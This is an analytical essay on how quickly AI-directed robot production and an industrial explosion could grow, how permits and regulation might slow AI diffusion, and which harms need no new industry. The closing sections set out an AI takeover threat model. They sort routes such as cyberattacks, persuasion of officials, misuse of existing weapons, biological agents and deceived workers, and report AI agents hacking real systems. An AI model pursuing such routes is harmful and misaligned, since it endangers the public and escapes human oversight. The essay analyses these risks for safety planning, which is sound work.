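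Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one index. The leading system's score rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold over the preceding year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. The robots are still slow, however, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

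Models that behave well in conversation can also misjudge a physical scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations designed to expose failures. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the Claude models nearly always chose safely when they read about the same situations as text. The paper also collects decades of failed forecasts about robots, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 estimate that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

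Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in AI Frontiers that control is the main thing robots lack. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines have long been able to do skilled work when controlled competently. If he is right, and control keeps improving at its recent pace, the next limit will be how many robots manufacturers can make.

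### Scaling up with people in the factories

Denain and Rivière (2026) examine that limit in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI. They suppose that robots can do most manual work and that demand for them is nearly unlimited, but that ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They leave out any help robots might give in building more robots.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has recently doubled every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. In the same year, manufacturers also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones.

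Any large increase has to wait for new factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require as much floor space as about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

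The scarcest components are precision gears called reducers, which also makes them a possible point of control. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, including about six planetary reducers, mostly for joints that carry weight. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. If every one went into a humanoid, manufacturers could make 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025.

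Suppliers could expand that output. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Existing plans would roughly quadruple production by 2030, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand jumped. Robots with very dexterous hands could each need three or more times as many reducers, which would reduce the number of robots that could be built.

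Wartime production provides separate evidence of how quickly industry can grow. US fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Growth was slower in the US synthetic rubber industry, which took four years to build from almost nothing despite huge government spending. It was faster among drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine, who went from small workshops to producing over 2 million drones a year.

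Denain and Rivière then consider a case in which demand jumps at the end of 2027. At wartime growth rates, humanoid production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate based on factories and gears is lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. By that estimate, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

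During those three years, the AI systems would still depend on a large human workforce. But the estimate is a weak guide to what happens afterwards, when robots could begin to replace those workers. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the times after the first few waves of production.

### Machines that make more machines

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a period in which AI systems direct human workers, before those workers become unnecessary. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and receive constant advice from an AI system, while others reorganise the whole factory. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: about twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

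The tenfold figure looks high. A steel mill already at capacity can't make ten times as much steel just by getting better advice, so much of the gain would have to wait for new equipment. The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from comparing top firms with average ones, which differ in more ways than management. Binder (2026) uses a much smaller number in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A plant that outperforms 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant, and he expects AI to close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants.

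Once robots can do all the physical work, they can build more robots and more of the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time from the value of what factories produce. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6).

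They then adjust the doubling time. Factories take time to build, and about half the cost of producing new equipment is human labour, which robots would have to replace at some cost. But automated factories could run day and night, and highly capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

A second method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot working around the clock at the pace of a very good worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker spreads the cost of its factory over many years, which it could not do if it had to build a new factory for every doubling. After correcting for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again get about a year.

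They call the work a rough research note and in one place widen the range to "a few years". The first method's ratio also covers only manufacturing. It leaves out power stations and mines, which supply factories with electricity and metal and may take longer to expand.

### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's calculation includes those other industries. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. One entry might give the amount of electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another the amount of aluminium used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry holds.

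Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes human workers from these tables, adds the robots and computers needed to replace them, and asks how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. In simplified form, the calculation is:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up as ingredients, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which every industry still gets the inputs it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

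As a simplified example, suppose an economy has a single industry in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires 80 cents' worth of machines. That leaves 50 cents for new machines, so the economy grows at 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 a year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.625, or about 1.1 years.

The real tables give a similar answer. Binder adds complications one at a time, here for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance:

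| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, buildings 6 months | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and their computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises only to 1.5 years. The doubling time depends much more on how long it takes to build the power stations, mills and machine tools.

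Binder assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires. In Part 3 he drops the assumption that robots would use today's production methods, which companies chose because labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap. A robot economy could leave out offices and driver's cabs, build machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that needed more workers and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

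All these figures depend on full automation. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

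### Why the first doubling takes longer

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already specialises in growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from about 5% to about 20%. Today's economy produces mostly consumer goods and services, so converting it would take time.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the fastest possible path from today's US economy to maximum growth, assuming that AI can automate all work and that people's consumption stays at its present level. In this model, machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them that it can easily divert resources to make more. Utilities, mainly electricity, are slowest because they already make up a large part of the economy and new power stations require a lot of equipment for what they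 produce.

If factories ran around the clock and new equipment came into use immediately, utilities would double in 2.4 years. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years and the second takes about two more. The robot population passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Tearing down houses and shops for parts would save at most a few months.

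Actual growth could be slower, because the model uses the best possible plan, which real investors would have to discover by trial and error. It could also be faster, because Binder keeps today's production methods in this part and assumes that companies don't start building robots and power stations until full automation arrives. They have reason to start earlier, because partly automated factories are profitable too.

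| Estimate | Who does the physical work | What grows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | People | Humanoids made per year | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, three years after demand jumps |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots | Number of robots and other machines | Doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Binder, economy already specialised in growth | Robots | All industrial output | Doubles in about a year |
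| Binder, starting from today's economy | Robots, once built | Electricity and other utilities | Doubles in about four years, then again in about two |

The estimates are more compatible than they first appear, because Denain and Rivière describe the first robot factories, while the others describe an economy in which robots already do the work. Binder finds his robot numbers broadly similar to Epoch AI's for the first few years, after allowing for the time needed to open the first factories.

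### From 3 million robots to 3 billion

Suppose robots and their factories become able to reproduce without people when there are 3 million robots. That is about one year's production at the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable for 2030. Billions of people do physical work, so 3 billion robots would be roughly comparable to the human workforce. Reaching that number would be a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take about ten years at a constant doubling time of one year.

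The doubling time would probably shrink, since production usually gets cheaper and faster as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the doubling time halves. Based on other industries, they expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings. Halving after every three doublings would match the rate for the economy as a whole.

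In that case the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes a month and a half:

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 5.375 years

| Doubling time halves after every | Time from 3 million to about 3 billion robots |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 years |
| 5 doublings | 7.5 years |
| 3 doublings | 5.4 years |
| 1 doubling | 2.0 years |

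The faster rows require factories to be built in weeks. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, which Binder treats as about the best current practice. If the doubling time fell to six months and then stopped falling, the 5.4 years would become 6.5 years.

Construction time matters more as growth speeds up, as a simple formula in Part 3 shows. Let k be the rate at which machines could copy themselves if new machines started work immediately, and let L be the delay before they actually start. The real growth rate g then satisfies:

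g = k × e^(−gL)

With k at 2 a year and a delay of six months, the economy doubles every 7.3 months. Making the machines twice as productive, so that k is 4, shortens the doubling time only to 4.9 months. Without the delay, the same improvement would have halved it, from 4.2 months to 2.1. For the economy to grow much faster, AI systems would have to shorten construction, for example with prefabricated parts and crews that work day and night. Binder thinks such crews could finish a large factory in three to six months.

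The starting number of robots matters too. Going from 16,000 robots to 3 million takes between seven and eight doublings, and companies might complete some or all of them before people lose oversight. AI systems might also need far fewer than 3 billion robots to keep their own chips and power running. If they start with 3 million and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, they would have 24 million after three years.

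### Can the power supply keep up?

The robots themselves would not strain the power supply at first. Binder assumes that each robot uses about 1 kilowatt. By his central estimate of a robot's computing needs, one 12-kilowatt server could control about 30 robots, which adds 0.4 kilowatts per robot. Three million robots would therefore need about 4.2 gigawatts, the output of roughly four large nuclear reactors. Three billion would need about 4.2 terawatts; the world now uses about 18. The mines, smelters and factories needed to build the robots would add much more demand.

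Besides construction time, new power stations face equipment backlogs, which are currently several years long for gas turbines and large transformers. Binder leaves out permit times and these backlogs in Part 3. He excludes the backlogs because they depend on how many orders are already waiting, and building a turbine takes less time than waiting for an order to reach the front of the queue. Excluding them makes sense for an economy that can build more turbine factories, but in the first few years they would still cause delays. An AI system, or a company working for it, could shorten its own wait by outbidding other customers or by taking over power that someone else already uses.

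Energy also limits growth in a more basic way, because building a power source uses energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Even if nothing else limited production, the number of panels would take at least 0.69 times that long to double, or about a week.

Today's silicon panels at large solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so a power supply built from them could not double in much less than eight months. A commenter on a repost of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that Davidson and Hadshar had underestimated this kind of limit for solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

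Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how far better engineering could push the limit. Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder designs a panel to last one year, made of thin plastic film with layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material. Robots would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples, and batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

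After adding the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in processing, Binder estimates that this system could double in about 16 days. Other versions take between ten days and a month to double, even with twelve days of transport between successive steps of the supply chain.

This limit is for a system that nobody has built. Manufacturers don't yet make the perovskite cells at scale, and researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, whereas a year is 8,760 hours. Checking that the panels and batteries last a year could take about a year, unless faster ageing tests proved reliable. The design also depends on already having plenty of robots to mine, manufacture and install everything. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out later, at around 100 terawatts, unless AI systems found other sources or designs.

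Cheap solar power would therefore do little to shorten the first few years, when robots are scarce. It matters more for how fast growth could become once robots are common, so people cannot count on limited electricity supply to keep the doubling time at a year or more by then.

### Would chips hold everything else back?

Robots need chips, and new factories for advanced chips take years to build. This hardly matters in Binder's model, because at his central estimate one server with eight advanced chips does the work of over a hundred people, and data centres make up only 0.5% of a fast-growing economy's output. But he takes the computing power needed to match a human brain from an earlier estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand.

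A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagrees, arguing that chip production is extremely complex, has long lead times, and could plausibly hold back growth, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the total and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more plants. He adds that he has not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

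An industry that makes up 0.5% of the economy can still stop the rest if nothing else can do its job and extra money cannot speed it up. Another commenter suggests that only the most advanced chips, which require a special kind of lithography, may be hard to scale up, and that older types would be easier. AI systems might also need far less computing power after a software intelligence explosion, so existing chips could control many more robots. Limited production of advanced chips would probably give people more time if each robot needs a lot of computing power, but little extra time if AI software becomes very efficient.

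### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

All the estimates so far involve large factories and long supply chains. Nanotechnology, in the sense used here, would replace them with tiny machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. It would remove the need for precision gears, car plants and perhaps even chip factories.

Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their weight for taking in material. Some of this advantage applies to machines much larger than atoms. An engineer commenting on Part 3 calculated that a machine shop with everything five times smaller could double its equipment in about five weeks.

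Living things show that fast copying is possible. Davidson and Hadshar note that populations of some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, and conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling. They place atomically precise manufacturing last, after factories that run without people.

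Davidson and Hadshar also extend the learning curves of ordinary industry until robots reach the limit of the Earth's solar energy. Their middle calculation gives doubling times of a few hours, and their most aggressive one gives less than a second. No robot could copy itself in less than a second, so learning curves are unreliable that far beyond the data.

The biological comparison is weak evidence as well. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove some physical things can double within days, but doubts that the same holds for machines built by AI. Binder points out that algae can double in hours but cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Nanotechnology would have to obey the same physics, so if it stored power overnight and moved it across a country, it would need much the same energy as his solar design and would double in weeks. If it did everything locally, he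 cannot rule out doubling times of several days.

The greater danger is that nanotechnology might arrive early. Davidson and Hadshar usually place it at the end of an industrial explosion, but they allow that AI might develop it quickly without one. AI systems would then not have to wait for robot factories. A kilogram of self-copying machines that doubled every week would become a million tonnes in 30 weeks, given enough energy and raw materials.

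Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Engineers have sketched designs, but Epoch AI knew of no public study of how long AI systems would need to build one. The first working machine would probably take many rounds of physical experiments, but the number is unknown. Estimates based on robots and factories therefore cannot rule out a much shorter delay.

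## Would laws, permits and organisations slow the spread of advanced AI?

Binder's construction times don't include the time needed to get permission to build. A power station needs a licence, a factory needs a building permit, and a company that buys robots has to reorganise its work around them. If these requirements slowed AI systems as much as they slow people, there would be more time for safeguards than the construction times alone suggest.

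### Why adjustment might take decades

The best-known argument for a slow spread comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so they do expect large effects. But they think those effects will take decades, because a new AI method changes little until companies have built products with it, people have learned to use the products, and organisations and laws have adjusted. Slides for a talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list a measure and some causes of delay for each stage:

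| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation (products) | AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Systems that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

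Self-driving cars took more than two decades to become products. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software again. This loop was slow because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could widen the tests only gradually. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself. Kapoor and Narayanan expect every sector, and sometimes every organisation, to need its own loop, because much of what employees know is unwritten and companies are reluctant to share sensitive data.

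"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects will arrive slowly "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", which would cover a software intelligence explosion. It reasons that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. That is doubtful for some risks. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during security tests, without any customer having to adopt them first.

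### Would the same limits hold for stronger systems?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they based their limits on how fast AI can spread on the much weaker systems of the 2010s. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. To install such a tool, a hospital has to sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

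Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that figures like this mix mundane uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The AI Futures Project also thinks the most aggressive adopters matter more than the average one. In its scenario, these are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so an intelligence explosion inside them could happen before hospitals or insurers adopt AI.

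The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, of which a software intelligence explosion is one form. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce systems that could overcome most of these obstacles. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group sees the two decades spent on self-driving cars as a sign that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and it expects this efficiency to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove them. For example, making an AI more capable does not by itself make a licensing office work faster.

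In a footnote, however, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their forecast of decades is therefore a poor guide to what would follow a software intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project agrees that industrial uses face more barriers, especially uses that require building robots and refitting factories, but doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable. The two sides therefore disagree most about how fast AI research could go and less about how fast factories could change.

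### How far had AI spread by 2026?

Most US firms still did not use AI at the start of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed a larger share of workers, 32%, because large firms adopt sooner. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI.

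Growth since then has been modest. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched. (The figures before and after November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Census Bureau began asking about any business function instead of only the production of goods and services.)

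Individual workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Some of them work for firms that have not formally adopted it.

Few firms use AI deeply. Of those that use it at all, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help with tasks that people still do. Only 2% of firms have cut jobs because of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studied ChatGPT inside companies, found that firms differ widely in how many employees use it and how much, and warned against equating adoption with an immediate change in productivity.

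AI has also spread quickly in some areas. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among the largest listed US companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology companies adopting it very quickly and others slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, while experts expect self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030. Unlike self-driving vehicles, coding assistants don't need new roads, insurance rules or vehicles.

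There is less evidence on public bodies. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but frequent use doesn't show that an agency has changed how it makes decisions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the data fit either view. AI may have had little effect on the wider economy so far because it is spreading slowly, or because firms are still paying the costs of reorganising and will see the gains later. The surveys also cover only firms choosing whether to buy a tool that people have to supervise, so they can't test how an AI system that could do a whole job would spread. Such a system would need much less reorganisation, and Binder expects its arrival to look more like an influx of skilled workers than like the spread of the car.

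### How long do permits take?

Physical projects wait longer for approval than software does. The company behind the SunZia power line across New Mexico and Arizona first applied for US federal permission in 2008 and broke ground in 2023. The US nuclear regulator took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the second entered service only in 2024. The US drug regulator aims to decide on a new medicine within ten months of accepting a standard application, or six months for a priority one, but the trials that precede the application take years.

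These are individual cases and official targets, not averages. But if power lines routinely took 15 years, the ordinary grid could not deliver Binder's four-year doubling of the electricity supply. A robot company in a hurry would more likely build generators next to its factory than wait for a long-distance line.

Some earlier technologies took even longer to spread. *Diffusion of clean technologies*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), measures the time from a technology's prototype to a 1% market share. Nuclear power in France took less than 20 years, solar panels more than 50, and direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, about 60. High costs and technical problems caused part of those delays, so laws and institutions alone do not explain them.

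### How the delays could disappear

Governments can set their own rules aside. The US regulator authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 32 days after the first results of its final trial, instead of the usual six to ten months, because people were dying. A government that believed a rival was about to build millions of robots could speed up permits for power stations in the same way. Emergency powers can also add barriers. Binder mentions that the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities.

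Builders can also move to another state or country to avoid regulation. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that if one US state regulates robots away, the factories will open in the next state. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a robot factory in China instead of in most Western countries would save over a year, even without any improvements from AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems, with the European Union relying on regulation and worker protection and China on the Communist Party's control of the economy. Both could restrain AI, but an industrial explosion would need only one large economy that chose not to.

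The third possibility is that AI systems get permission themselves, by doing the paperwork or by persuading the people who decide. Much of the time it takes to get a permit is spent on surveys, forms, legal arguments and replies to objections, and AI could write most of these in hours.

Decisions may remain slow even if AI makes paperwork cheaper. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that costs did not fall when lawyers began to exchange documents digitally, because each side used the greater volume of documents to burden the other. Opponents of a power station could similarly use AI to write more objections. Even if both sides finish their work instantly, a judge still has to read it and decide. Chang (2026) adds that when complying with rules becomes cheaper, politicians may write more of them, which would cancel some of the savings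 in work.

Judges and officials could decide faster by letting AI systems read the files and recommend decisions. Curl and colleagues warn that human decision-makers can speed up only so far without giving up adequate oversight. Once people could no longer check what the most capable systems were doing, an office that relied on those systems would still issue permits, but its approval would no longer be an independent human check.

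The effect of persuasion is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but AI systems have since been more persuasive than expert humans in experiments. Officials may not need to act against their interests, because approving a factory could look like the right decision if the applicant offers jobs, cheap goods and tax revenue.

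### Is restraint unstable?

Binder goes further and argues that no country could refuse to automate its industry for long. If the United States refused while China went ahead, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. The temptation to automate would never go away, and Binder concludes that someone would give in to it.

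The pressure not to wait depends on the growth rate. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. If it took four, a two-year head start would mean only about 1.4 times the production (2 to the power of 2/4). A country that waited would therefore fall behind much less in the early years than later, although governments that foresaw the later growth might still be unwilling to wait.

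States have held back some powerful technologies, with mixed results. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, compares two of them. Limits on nuclear weapons have partly worked. Nine countries have these weapons today, many fewer than could have built them. The limits required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

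Limits on encryption failed. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors for its own use and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of one algorithm on a T-shirt. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Civil supersonic flight is a third case. US regulators effectively banned it over land in 1973, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that airlines cared more about saving fuel than about speed anyway. The ban also did not cover military aircraft.

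Like a nuclear weapons programme, a robot factory is a physical project that inspectors could see being built, and it needs land, power, precision gears and chips. The AI that runs the robots, however, is software and can be copied, like encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A country that gave up robot factories would also forgo a doubling of its industry, a much larger economic reward than nuclear weapons offer, so restraint would probably be harder than the nuclear record suggests.

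Even so, Binder's argument doesn't settle whether restraint could be useful. He asks whether an industrial explosion would eventually happen, so he calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But people trying to finish safeguards might have only those few years. An agreement bound to collapse after five years would still be worth having, even though it would fail by Binder's standard.

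### Delay that someone can rely on

A delay is worth having only if someone can count on it. A queue for electrical transformers, a short-staffed planning office and a company's reluctance to change its software all slow the spread of advanced AI, but nobody maintains these delays for the sake of safety. Each ends when someone finds enough money, changes a rule or switches supplier. A delay is dependable if a particular person or body can keep it in place, notices attempts to get round it, and has reason to maintain it when a powerful applicant wants it removed. Export controls on a scarce component with few suppliers come closer to meeting these conditions than a slow planning office does.

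Ordinary permits mostly don't work as safeguards against advanced AI, even when they take years. A planning authority checks a factory's noise, traffic and emissions, and has no reason to ask which AI system will control the machines. If the plans meet the standards, the authority has to approve them. A licence designed as a safeguard would require different checks. Either kind of permit delays only those who apply for one, so it could slow an AI system expanding openly through a legitimate company, but not one breaking into computers.

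Anyone setting a deadline for safeguards should therefore give incidental delay little weight when estimating how soon dangerous uses of AI could arrive. They should count it in full when estimating how long defences will take, because hospitals and power companies can't ignore their regulators or spend money they don't have. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same distinction. In their theory, slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their preferred response is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Building it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe a US government hampered by an accumulation of points at which someone can block a decision.

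Interviews with people who run essential services, reported in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), describe similar problems. One participant said that organisations with five-year planning cycles could not move quickly enough to use a new technology. Another worked under four-year regulatory cycles, in which an investment that nobody anticipated early could miss its chance. Some staff used AI tools without waiting for their employers' approval, so slow approval delayed the supervised systems while unsupervised ones were already in use.

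## Which harms would not have to wait for new industry?

The years needed to build robots and power stations protect people only from plans that require new ones. Other plans could use computers, laboratories, weapons and workers that already exist. Luuk describes two ways a capable system might cause a catastrophe quickly. Either a dangerous machine already exists and only a narrow authorisation step keeps the system from using it, or every important step happens inside computers. If the system has to invent something physical first, he expects slow tests to delay it.

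The table sorts the possible routes more finely, by the physical steps they would still need.

| Route | Physical steps that remain | What would have to be true for it to be fast |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer systems | None, unless the attacker wants to damage equipment | Attackers can reach important systems over a network and find flaws faster than defenders fix them |
| Persuasion and political capture | None beyond what people do on the system's advice | A few people can make a decision that is hard to undo, and they trust the system |
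| Misuse of existing weapons and machines | Only their use | The machines accept remote commands, or very few people have to approve |
| Biological agents | Laboratory work and release | Existing knowledge is enough, skilled people or machines are available, and nobody notices |
| Hired or deceived workers | Whatever the plan requires, at human speed | The system has money, and the workers don't know or don't care what the work is for |
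| Newly built robot forces | Factories, parts and electricity | Companies have already built most of the robots before people lose oversight |

A real plan would probably combine several routes. For example, a system might steal money through a cyberattack and use it to hire people.

### Attacks on computer systems

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. Even Luuk accepts that a capable system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure.

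Most breaches are far from catastrophic. To cause lasting, large-scale harm, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep essential services down for longer than people can cope without them. An AI system that shut down the power grid would also risk cutting power to its own chips.

The greater danger may be what an attack makes possible later. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems running outside their developers' computers could form persistent networks that are hard to contain and act against human interests. They also note that defenders can use AI, so protection might keep pace with the threat in mostly digital fields. In that case, an attack would be fast mainly if the attacker's system were much better than the defenders'.

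### Can AI systems talk their way into power?

An AI system might cause harm without weapons or robots by persuading the right people. Chan and colleagues worry that someone with secret access to a leading AI system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. They add that once governments automate important state functions, fewer people would have to cooperate for someone to seize power.

AI systems are already very persuasive in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The best human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about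 eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed minds more, and the total number of these claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones.

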